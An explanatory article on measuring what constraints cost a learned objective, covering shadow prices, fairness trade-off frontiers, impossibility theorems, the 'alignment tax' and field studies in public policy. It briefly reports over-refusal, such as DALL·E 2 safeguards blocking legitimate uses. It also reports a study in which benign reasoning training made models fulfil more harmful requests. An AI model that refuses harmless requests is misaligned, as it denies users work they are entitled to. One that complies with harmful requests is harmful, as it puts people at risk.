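# Measuring what constraints cost a learned objective: fairness, safety and preference training

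## What does it mean for a constraint to have a cost?

In machine learning, the cost of a constraint is the performance a model loses by meeting a requirement other than performing well. Developers train a model to score highly on a measured quantity, called the primary objective, such as the share of loan defaults it predicts correctly or the number of exam questions it answers. A bank may also want its model to approve men and women at similar rates, and a chatbot's developer may want it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Such a requirement becomes a constraint when someone expresses it as a limit that a second measured quantity must not exceed.

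Researchers have tried to measure these costs in fair classification, in safe reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward) and in language models, mostly in separate literatures that use different terms. Some studies report a loss of several points, others no loss, and a few a gain. The results differ partly because the models and data differ, and partly because the studies calculate the cost by comparing different pairs of quantities. Optimisation theory has long had exact definitions for these comparisons.

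### The best score at each limit

Write x for everything the developer is free to choose, which may be a single decision threshold or the billions of weights in a neural network. Write J(x) for the score and C(x) for the amount of violation. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook, pose the general problem as minimising one function while several others stay at or below their limits. The solution is the point with the smallest value among all the points that respect the limits. Turned round for a score that one wants to be large, and with a single limit b, this gives

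V(b) = the largest J(x) among all x with C(x) ≤ b.

The cost of the constraint at limit b is V with no limit at all, minus V(b).

In a simple example, a developer chooses a number x between 0 and 1, where the score is J = 1 − x² and the violation is C = 1 − x. Without a constraint, the developer picks x = 0, which gives a score of 1 and a violation of 1. Limiting the violation to at most b rules out every x below 1 − b. Because the score falls as x rises, the best remaining choice is x = 1 − b, so the highest achievable score is V(b) = 1 − (1 − b)².

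| Limit b | Best score V(b) | Cost | Slope of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.9 costs 0.01, while tightening it by the same amount from 0.1 to 0 costs 0.19. A limit above 1 costs nothing, because the developer's free choice already satisfies it. In optimisation, a constraint binds when the free choice would break it, and only a binding constraint can have a cost.

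The last column is the shadow price, the amount the score falls per unit of further tightening. Anstee's *Proof of Marginal Values* states that in linear programmes, where the score and constraints are all straight-line functions, a small change in the limit changes the best score by about the price times the size of that change. In the curved example above, the price at b = 0.5 is 1, so tightening by a further 0.1 should lower the score by about 0.10, and the actual drop is 0.11. The approximation gets worse for larger changes. The price near b = 1 is close to zero, but it would be badly wrong to conclude from this that the constraint could be tightened all the way without lowering the score.

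The standard method for solving such problems also produces shadow prices. It subtracts from the score λ times the amount by which the violation exceeds the limit, where λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove that λ at the solution equals the slope of V. The proof differentiates the best value with respect to the limit. Two of the resulting terms vanish, one because x is already optimal, so a small change in x has no first-order effect, and the other because a binding constraint holds with equality. The remaining term is λ. If the constraint does not bind, λ is zero. In the example, setting the derivative −2x + λ to zero gives λ = 2x, which is 2(1 − b), as in the table.

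A shadow price has units. For a fairness constraint, the units might be points of accuracy per point of difference between two groups. For a chatbot, they might be points on a mathematics test per percentage point of harmful requests answered. Ranking these two shadow prices requires deciding how much a point of each violation matters.

### What counts as a violation

Fairness constraints usually concern a classifier, a model that gives each person a yes or a no. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, and Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, measure its violation as the absolute difference between the two rates. If a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the violation is 15 points, and a tolerance of 5 points would rule that classifier out. Equal opportunity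 requires the bank to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in each group (equal true-positive rates). Equalized odds adds the same requirement for applicants who would default (equal false-positive rates).

Whether a constraint has a cost can depend on which fairness measure is used. Suppose the 60 and the 45 approved applicants are exactly the ones who would repay. The classifier is then perfect and satisfies equalized odds with no loss of accuracy, but it violates demographic parity by 15 points. To get within a tolerance of 5, the bank must make at least ten wrong decisions out of 200, by approving people who will default or rejecting people who would repay, which lowers its accuracy by at least 5 points. Taufiq and colleagues observe that the cost also depends on the data. A constraint on racial disparity reduces accuracy less on crime records from a community where rates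 are equal across groups than on records from one where they are unequal for historical reasons, so a uniform rule such as "violation below 10%" can require some users to give up much more accuracy than others.

The most common intervention for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Without a limit, this training can move the model far from ordinary text, so developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, typically the one they started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when the two are identical. It averages, over the trained model's own outputs, the logarithm of how much more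 probable each output is than under the reference model. If the reference model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time and the trained model does so nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

RLHF therefore contains a constraint, with reward as the objective and KL divergence as the measure of violation. But people who discuss the cost of RLHF generally treat the whole procedure as the constraint, and by cost they mean the loss of other abilities, such as translation or arithmetic.

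Over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request, is another quantity to measure. It makes a system less useful in a way that ordinary benchmarks may not detect. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike (2022), who then worked at OpenAI, counts it as lost performance. Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, whose cautious safeguards made some legitimate uses harder.

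### Tracing the curve with a weighted sum

Plotting V(b) against b gives the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. Each point on it is the best score available at that level of violation. The usual way to trace the frontier is scalarisation, which combines the two quantities into J − λC and maximises it for different values of the weight λ. In the example, 1 − x² − λ(1 − x) is largest at x = λ/2, so a weight of 0.2 gives the point with violation 0.9 and a weight of 1 gives the point with violation 0.5. The weight that gives a point is the shadow price there.

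This works because the frontier in the example bulges outwards. Each weight sets the slope of a straight line that is lowered until it touches the curve, and if the curve has a dent, the line can never touch the bottom of it. If the violation stays at 1 − x but the score becomes (1 − x)², then V(b) = b², and a developer with a limit of 0.5 can reach a score of 0.25. No weight selects that point, because the weighted sum b² − λb is U-shaped in b and so always largest at one end. For any weight below 1 the maximum is the unconstrained model, and for any weight above 1 it is the model with no violation and no score. Someone sweeping λ would see results jump from one extreme to the other and might conclude that no compromise existed.

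One solution is to impose the limit directly. The other is to randomise between the two extreme models. Using each half the time gives an average violation of 0.5 and an average score of 0.5, whereas a single model with a violation of 0.5 scores at most 0.25. Randomising only helps where the limit applies to averages, and a loan applicant may reasonably object to being assessed by a randomly chosen model.

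Neural networks present a further difficulty because gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly, while counts of yes-or-no decisions jump as the weights change. Developers therefore substitute a smooth stand-in for the count. Taufiq and colleagues train on the ordinary classification loss plus λ times such a stand-in. One that they cite for demographic parity is the difference between the two groups' average scores. This difference can be zero even when the real violation is large. Suppose every member of one group scores 0.6, while in the other group half score 1.0 and half score 0.2. Both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves everyone in the first group and only half of the second.

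### Three different frontiers

V(b) is the best score among all x, so it depends on what x can be. The broadest choice is to let x be any rule that turns inputs into decisions, and to score it on the whole population the data came from. Only the information in the inputs limits this population frontier. For example, a bank that knows only an applicant's postcode cannot predict repayment perfectly, however good its model is.

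The frontier can also be restricted to models in one class, such as logistic regressions or neural networks of a given design. Taufiq and colleagues aim to estimate this restricted frontier. They exchange the axes, defining it as the smallest violation among models in the class with at least a given accuracy. Both quantities are defined over the full data distribution, so the frontier can't be computed exactly from a finite sample.

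Published plots show the curve that a particular training procedure reached, as measured on a particular test set. Readers, and sometimes authors, mistake it for the population frontier and speak of "the" trade-off between fairness and accuracy as if it were a property of the world.

Taufiq and colleagues show that a plotted curve of unfairness against accuracy can easily mislead. Using COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending, they evaluated a single trained model on two different test splits and got two different curves. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve shows visibly more unfairness than the other. Anyone comparing two methods this way would have concluded that one was better, even though both curves came from the same model. A third curve, from a badly trained model, lay outside the range that sampling error could explain.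 They trace the gap between estimated and true curves to limited data and to the smooth stand-in loss, and build confidence intervals to allow for estimation error.

On the full population, the three curves have a fixed order, because the best of all rules performs at least as well as the best in a class, which performs at least as well as the one training found. The costs have no fixed order, because each is the difference between performance with and without the constraint, and both can vary from curve to curve. For example, if the only model in a class approves everybody, it already satisfies demographic parity and has no predictive skill to lose, so imposing demographic parity has zero cost. A small measured cost can therefore mean either that the constraint takes little away from a good model or that the model was never good enough to lose much.

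### Why a true cost is never negative

Adding a constraint can only remove options. Every x that satisfies the limit was also available without it, so the best x in the smaller set cannot be better than the best x in the larger one. V therefore never rises as the limit tightens, and the cost is zero or more. This holds for J and C of any shape and for any kind of model.

Measured costs can still be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested how making a language model behave like a polite and honest assistant affects its abilities. To produce this behavior, they put a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing fourteen fictional conversations with such an assistant, before every task. They ran models fine-tuned on Python code on two sets of programming problems, with and without the prompt. The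 smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better.

The prompt cannot have made a better result possible, because anyone running the model without the constraint could also have used the prompt. One explanation for the improvement is that the unprompted run was not the best available without the constraint. Askell and colleagues mention that they had not tuned their sampling settings, and that the settings were not optimal for the measure they reported. The other explanation is that the tests measured something different from what the models had learned to do. Training had taught them to continue text as its writers would have, bugs included, while the tests counted working programs, so there was no reason to expect the unconstrained model to be optimal on the tests.

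Chance belongs with the second explanation, because a finite test set is a slightly different measure from the population. Incidental details of presentation belong there too. On Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, Askell and colleagues found that the prompt slightly lowered the score at every model size, but changing the question's formatting moved the score far more than the prompt did.

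A little algebra covers these cases. Say that the unconstrained run falls short of V without a limit by u, and that the constrained run falls short of V(b) by c. Then

measured cost = true cost + c − u.

If a constraint truly costs 1 point, the constrained run falls 1 point short of its best possible score, and a carelessly tuned baseline falls 3 points short of its own, the experiment will show a gain of 1 point. If the shortfalls were swapped, it would show a loss of 3. A measured gain is useful for choosing between the two trained models, and it proves that the baseline had room to improve on that metric, but the true cost of the constraint could still be zero or more.

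### "Price of fairness" and "alignment tax"

The phrase "price of fairness" comes from operations research. "The Price of Fairness", a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis on dividing resources among several parties, uses it for the fraction of total benefit lost when a planner chooses a fair division over the one with the largest total. Writers on fair classification took up the phrase for lost accuracy, but many later figures are differences rather than fractions. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, the difference is 4 percentage points and the fraction lost is 5%.

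"Alignment tax" started as an informal term for whatever extra it takes to build an AI system that does what people want. Christiano (2020) discussed ways of reducing it in *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and persuading developers to accept it. The entry gives "safety tax" as a synonym, though that term is also used more narrowly for what a model loses through safety training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave "alignment tax" its experimental meaning of a difference in test scores.

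Leike then split the tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. Only lost performance is a cost in the sense of V(b), and Leike defines it separately for each capability, so a model can lose performance on translation and gain it on something else. Leike also proposes measuring the tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to regain the old score, which can be converted into money. If the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but by the convention of the first example it should be 30%, since the model would have generated one of the four answers anyway.

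According to Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, the term still had no mathematical definition. Young's proposal treats a model's internal state as a vector, in which safety is one direction and a capability is another, with an angle α between them. Alignment training may shift the vector by a distance of at most B, a budget that stands in for the KL penalty. For a capability change ΔC, the greatest possible safety gain is then

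ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young writes that the trade-off vanishes when the directions are at right angles. That holds if the baseline is the model before training, because using the whole budget for safety leaves capability unchanged. But the formula gives a quarter circle at that angle, and using the same budget for capability would have raised it by B. If the baseline is instead the best reachable model, as V(b) requires, full safety costs B.

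Young's "tax rate" is the squared overlap between the safety direction and the capabilities. Squaring discards the sign of the overlap, so the rate is 1 both when the two directions coincide and when they are opposite. Young reads a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss, but this is true only when the directions are opposite, where every gain in safety takes away an equal amount of capability. When they coincide, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together.

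## Why are some constraints nearly free and others expensive?

A constraint that the best unconstrained model already satisfies does not reduce performance. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed when this happens for fairness constraints. They compare each person's probability of the outcome being predicted, such as repaying a loan, with the person's probability of belonging to a particular group, such as women. If the two rise and fall together, choosing likely repayers also favors that group, so even a loose limit on the gap in approval rates changes the classifier's decisions. If they are nearly unrelated, the best unconstrained classifier is already nearly fair, and only a very tight limit has any effect. The limit also matters less when the inputs barely reveal group membership, because people in both groups then have similar inputs and receive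 similar decisions.

### Small changes near an optimum

Once a constraint binds, the first small reduction in violation is usually very cheap. A smooth function is flat at its maximum, so moving a small distance d away from the best choice lowers the score by about ½hd², where h measures how sharply the score curves there. The violation is generally not flat at the same point, and falls by about gd, where g is its slope. To cut the violation by ε, the developer must move a distance ε/g, and so

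cost ≈ hε²/(2g²).

The drop in score grows with the square of the reduction in violation, so a tenth of the reduction causes a hundredth of the drop. In the earlier example with score 1 − x² and violation 1 − x, h is 2 and the size of g is 1, so the score drops by ε². A neural network has many weights to adjust. If their effects on the score do not interact, g²/h becomes a sum with one term per weight, so each additional weight that affects the violation makes the drop in score smaller.

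The argument holds only if the peak is smooth. Menon and Williamson plot a case in which the inputs determine the outcome with certainty, and the trade-off is a straight line once the constraint binds. Every decision the developer changes to even out the groups is certain to be a mistake, so the first change adds as much error as the last. When they replace the certain outcomes with probabilities that vary smoothly from person to person, the line becomes a curve.

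*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about language models. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs, such as one that separates harmless answers from harmful ones. The paper derives that good behaviour at first rises in proportion to the vector's strength, while the chance of answering unrelated questions correctly falls with the square of the strength. On an unrelated question, the vector acts like random noise, making some wrong answers more likely and others less likely. These effects cancel to first order, leaving a quadratic loss. In a simplified form of the paper's formula, if a given strength lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 79.4%, doubling that strength would lower it to 77.5%.

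Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness, so it proves that strong steering reduces helpfulness but can't prove that weak steering preserves it. The evidence for weak steering comes from their experiments, in which they steered language models with vectors for behaviours such as harmlessness and tested them on question answering and coding. Helpfulness fell slowly at first, as the formula describes.

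### Many models with nearly the same score

Very different models sometimes score almost equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. The set of all models within a small margin of the best score is called the Rashomon set. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) notes that two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of all cases, because they may be wrong about different people.

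Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. One model wrongly approves ten people in group A and wrongly rejects ten in group B, so it approves 60 people in A and 40 in B. A second model makes five mistakes of each kind in each group, so it approves 50 in each. Both models classify 90% of applicants correctly, but the first has a 20-point gap in approval rates and the second has none. A bank using the first model could switch to the second and satisfy demographic parity without losing accuracy.

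This matters in American discrimination law, where a firm can defend a practice that burdens one group more heavily by showing that it serves a business goal. A plaintiff can respond by pointing to an alternative that serves the goal equally well with less disparity (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024). *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative usually exists, because a company would have to be lucky to have found the least discriminatory of all equally accurate models. Finding a less discriminatory model than the current one takes only some effort, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

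*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) presents a method that searches directly for the smallest disparity among models that perform well enough, and finds that in many settings these models differ substantially in fairness. For models within 1% of the best on COMPAS arrest data, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) suggests using fairness as a tie-breaker and choosing the model whose accuracy differs least between African-American defendants and others.

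Multiplicity has limits. If the developer could use any rule and knew the whole population, exact ties would be rare, because only people with a probability of exactly one half could be classified either way with equal accuracy. Near-ties arise because a test set is too small to separate two models, because the developer considers only one class of model, or because many people are close to the borderline. The Rashomon set may also contain few models of the kind a developer wants. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) drew 1,000 linear models at random and found that, on two of the datasets, none were good enough to belong to the set. Once a developer has picked the fairest model within the margin, any further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy.

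### The best rule under demographic parity

For demographic parity, a short calculation gives the best possible rule. Let q be a person's true probability of repaying, given everything the inputs reveal. Approving that person is a mistake with probability 1 − q, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability q. Approving rather than rejecting them therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2q. This is negative when q is above ½, so the best rule without a constraint is to approve everyone above that threshold.

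Now suppose this rule approves group A at a higher rate than group B, and let π be a group's share of the population. One more approval moves a small group's approval rate further than a large group's, in proportion to 1/π. An approval in group A widens the gap and an approval in group B narrows it. If the developer charges a price λ for each unit of gap, approval changes the total by 1 − 2q + λ/π in group A and by 1 − 2q − λ/π in group B. Approving whenever the total falls gives

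- group A: approve if q > ½ + λ/(2π)
- group B: approve if q > ½ − λ/(2π)

with each group's own π. Menon and Williamson proved that the best rule has one fixed threshold per group. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the thresholds in this form and use them to estimate trade-off curves, and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) has the same formula. The developer raises λ until the gap is within the tolerance. Nothing needs retraining, which is why people call this approach postprocessing.

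The final λ is the shadow price, in points of accuracy per point of gap. Sharma and colleagues show that it never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population, so for two groups of equal size it need not exceed half a point. A perfect classifier loses the full half point because it has no doubtful cases to reassign.

Menon and Williamson show that if the developer cannot use group membership as an input, the threshold varies from person to person and is higher for people whose other characteristics suggest that they belong to group A. The rule also changes for equal opportunity, which concerns only applicants who would repay. The penalty for an approval is then proportional to q, and the threshold in group A becomes 1/(2 − λ/π), where π is now the share of the population who belong to group A and would repay. For group B, the minus sign becomes a plus.

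### Two pairs of groups

Two examples show how quickly a constraint's harm to the objective can grow. Both have equal-sized groups, so the thresholds are ½ + λ and ½ − λ. Group A's true probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1 in both examples. Group B's are uniform between 0 and 0.8 in the mild case, and between 0 and 0.4 in the severe case.

In the mild case, a threshold of ½ approves 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B. With the adjusted thresholds, the rates are ½ − λ for group A and (0.3 + λ)/0.8 for group B, which are equal when λ is 1/18, or about 0.056. In the severe case, a threshold of ½ approves nobody in group B, and the adjusted rates are equal when λ is 3/14, or about 0.214.

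| | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates without the constraint (A, B) | 50%, 37.5% | 50%, 0% |
| Gap to close | 12.5 points | 50 points |
| Thresholds under parity (A, B) | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.714, 0.286 |
| Approval rate under parity | 44.4% | 28.6% |
| Error rate without the constraint | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| Error rate under parity | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Cost of parity | 0.35 points | 6.8 points |
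| Shadow price at parity | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Closing four times the gap adds nearly twenty times as many mistakes. In the mild case, the bank changes its decision about 6.25% of applicants. They are all close to the borderline, so each change adds an average of 0.056 mistakes. In the severe case, the bank changes its decision about 25% of applicants, and each change adds an average of 0.27 mistakes. It turns away people in group A with a 70% chance of repaying and approves people in group B with a 30% chance.

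The mild case follows the quadratic rule exactly. For a gap G between two equal groups, the cost of closing it is

G²/(2(a + b)),

where a and b are the densities of the two groups at the borderline, here 1 and 1.25. The more borderline people there are, the cheaper parity becomes. By the quadratic rule alone, the severe case would cost sixteen times as much as the mild one. The rule breaks down because group B has nobody between 0.4 and 0.5, so even the bank's first additional approvals there go to people who will probably default.

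Tolerating some gap avoids the part of the adjustment that lowers accuracy most. In the severe case, closing the first 12.5 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.76 points, while closing the last 12.5 lowers it by 2.5. If the bank may keep a gap of 12.5 points, it avoids more than a third of the accuracy loss from full parity.

### Criteria that cannot hold together

Some combinations of fairness constraints cannot be satisfied together. Researchers studying educational and employment tests found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, and a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, the commercial risk score behind the dataset of that name, revived the subject. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk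 rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of those rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings follow from the same arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who reoffend. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score misses, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it rates as high-risk. Then

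FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different p but the same PPV, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward County data Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV were 65% and FNR were 35% in both groups, the formula would give an FPR of 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for three things:

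- Calibration: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out positive.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: so should people who turn out negative.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If people who turn out positive have an average score of y and everyone else has an average score of x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If p differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

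These theorems concern feasibility, not accuracy. When no available model meets all the limits, there is no best constrained score, so the cost is undefined. Allowing small differences between groups can make the limits feasible and the cost defined. In the COMPAS calculation, suppose PPV is 67.5% for black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants, and FNR is 37.5% and 32.5%, respectively. The false-positive rates are then 31% and 26%, so allowing 5-point differences in PPV and FNR shrinks the difference in false-positive rates from 14 points to about 5. The formula does not guarantee that a model with these rates can be built, but *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports experiments on five real datasets in which many models came within a small margin of equality on all three measures, even with moderately different base rates.

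Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This is consistent with the experiments, because a looser tolerance allows a larger difference in base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results to any finite list of criteria, showing that two groups can still differ in some respect that none of the criteria measures. A list thorough enough to rule out such differences would again be subject to the older theorems. Approximate fairness is still possible here too, because removing only part of the information about group membership can leave the inputs useful for prediction.

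### Young's geometric theory for language models

Nobody knows the true probabilities that would give an exact rule for a language model. Young's formula instead uses the angle α between the safety and capability directions and the budget B. The second-order argument applies here too. Suppose cos α is −0.13, so the two directions conflict slightly. Using the whole budget for safety gives a safety gain of B and lowers capability by 0.13B. Holding capability constant gives a safety gain of 0.99B, so giving up 1% of the safety gain avoids the whole capability loss. With several capabilities and a tax rate of τ, the safety gain with every capability held constant is B√(1 − τ), so even a tax rate of 0.25 leaves 87% of the maximum.

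The theory predicts how the tax rate changes with model size. Young assumes that a network represents more features than its internal state has dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap slightly. The tax rate then has two parts. One comes from tasks that share something with safety, as persuasive writing may share skills with manipulation. This part stays the same in larger models. The other comes from the overlap between unrelated features, and is about m/d for m unrelated capabilities in a state with d dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it would be 0.024 at 4,096 dimensions and half that at 8,192. If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, this second part doesn't shrink. Young suggests plotting the tax for each task against model width to see which taxes fall towards zero and which level off.

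This plan has a problem because the tax rate is the square of the overlap, which removes its sign. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but training for maximum safety raises capability by half the budget at 60 degrees and lowers it by half the budget at 120. A corollary on "negative tax" covers the case where the overlap is positive and improving a capability can help safety, but the tax rate is still a square. A task that benefits from safety training could therefore appear in Young's plot as a permanent tax. Reporting cos α with its sign would solve this for a single capability.

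In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a signed overlap in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took the safety direction from the difference between refusing and complying, and the reasoning direction from the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. The overlap was negative throughout the middle and later layers, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. Their definitions differ slightly from Young's, but a value this small would imply that safety and reasoning are almost independent.

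The models' behaviour changed more than one would expect from that number. After Zhu and colleagues trained the models on reasoning examples with no harmful content, the share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion one. Overlap between directions and refusal rates are measured in different units, and a small internal shift may turn many refusals into answers. The geometry also fits the larger model better than the smaller. In the larger model, training moved the internal state away from safety in every layer of the range the researchers examined most closely, while in the smaller one the shifts went both ways and averaged almost zero. Two training runs on a 14-billion model did not show the effect. Still, a penalty on movement along the safety direction restored safety and preserved the reasoning scores,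 as one would expect if the conflict is slight.

Researchers disagree about whether safety has a direction of its own. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds that small, low-rank safety updates are nearly at right angles to the main directions of the original weights, and gives this as the reason they reduce general ability so little. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. Updates along the leading directions of alignment training had unusually large effects, but they increased mathematical skill after training on mathematics and harmfulness after training on harmful answers. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of both and then removed those directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.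 The two papers' results can both be true, since a small update may barely disturb existing abilities even if it uses directions that other kinds of learning also use. But the second result makes it doubtful that anyone can measure a safety direction in advance and use it to predict how much ability safety training will take away, as Young hopes.

No direct test of Young's predictions appears to exist. Young notes that several earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, because any model with an adjustable degree of conflict would also fit them, and leaves the experiment on model size to future work. The nearest evidence comes from earlier studies reviewed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026). In one family of models, preference training lowered scores below about 10 billion parameters and raised them at 13 and 52 billion. Young predicts a shrinking tax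 for incidental overlap, but the tax rate is squared, so it cannot be negative and cannot describe a gain. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, measured a slight loss on Lambada that did not depend on model size. Most of the comparisons that Canale reviews cover only two to five model sizes, too few to distinguish a tax that levels off from one that is still falling.

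## How much accuracy does fairness cost in practice?

Two field studies appear to disagree about how much is lost by making a model fairer, partly because they measured the loss in different units and partly because they required different things of their models. In public programmes that choose whom to help, researchers made a model's selections far more even across groups and lost at most about one percentage point of precision. For pretrial detention in Florida, other researchers estimated that meeting common definitions of fairness would raise violent crime by 4% to 9%.

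### Choosing whom to help

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or places. In each, a model ranks the cases by risk and the organisation helps those at the top. Three of the problems came from the researchers' own work with governments, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for American teachers.

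| Setting | Outcome predicted | Places | Share with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| El Salvador | Pupil does not return to school | 10,000 | 25% | Pupils old for their grade, and others |
| DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

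The primary objective was precision, the share of selected cases that turn out to have the outcome. The constraint was equal opportunity, which requires the programme to reach the same share of the people who need help in each group. This share is called recall. In the unadjusted models, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others in Johnson County, and the difference between groups reached 250% in El Salvador. Precision could also have fallen substantially under the constraint, because it started at about twice that of random selection in three settings and more than four times in Johnson County.

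To close the gaps, the researchers gave each group its own cut-off. Lowering a group's cut-off can only raise its recall, so for a fixed total number of places, only one combination of cut-offs equalises recall. They compared adjusting a single model with building a composite, which uses for each group the model that ranks its members best. They trained on older data, set the cut-offs on a later cohort and measured the results on a still later one, as a working programme would have to. They repeated this for five to ten cohorts in each setting.

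Average precision differed by no more than one percentage point between the adjusted and unadjusted models in any setting. In an initial test on a single Johnson County cohort, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points across all the candidate models. Recall there had been 40–100% higher for white people than for Black people, and it became roughly equal after the adjustment. Significance tests found no loss of precision in any setting, but with so few cohorts they could easily have missed a small one, so the size of the differences is better evidence than the p-values.

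The composite worked less well for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up about 11% of each cohort. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect overfitting. The model that looks best on a small group may look best only by chance, and if the researchers overestimate how many cases it will find, they give the group too few places. When they resampled the data to make the group larger, the shortfall disappeared at a share of about 20%.

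### Why the loss was so small

A hypothetical outreach programme has 500 places, half of which go to people who would return to jail. It reaches 200 of the 1,500 such people in group A and 50 of the 750 in group B, so recall is 13% in A and 7% in B. To equalise recall, the programme moves places from the lowest-ranked people selected in A to the highest-ranked people passed over in B.

If everyone near the cut-off has about a 40% chance of returning to jail, the first swap loses almost nothing. Suppose that by the last swap, the person losing a place has a 44% chance and the person gaining it has a 36% chance. About 85 swaps then bring recall to 11% in both groups, and each loses an average of 0.04 correct selections. The programme selects 3.4 fewer people who would return to jail, and its precision falls from 50% to 49.3%.

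Scarce places also keep the recall gap between groups small in absolute terms. In El Salvador, about 75,000 of the 300,000 pupils in a yearly cohort would drop out. A list of 10,000 pupils with twice the precision of random selection finds about 5,000 of them, so overall recall is only 7%. When recall is this low, one group can have twice the recall of another with a gap of only a few percentage points, which takes relatively few swaps to close.

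Rodolfa and colleagues offer a related explanation. When places are scarce, the cut-off is high and there are many true cases on both sides of it, so small changes to the cut-offs change recall substantially. The researchers expected larger losses in programmes with more places, but when they varied the list length in Johnson County, precision was essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every length they tried.

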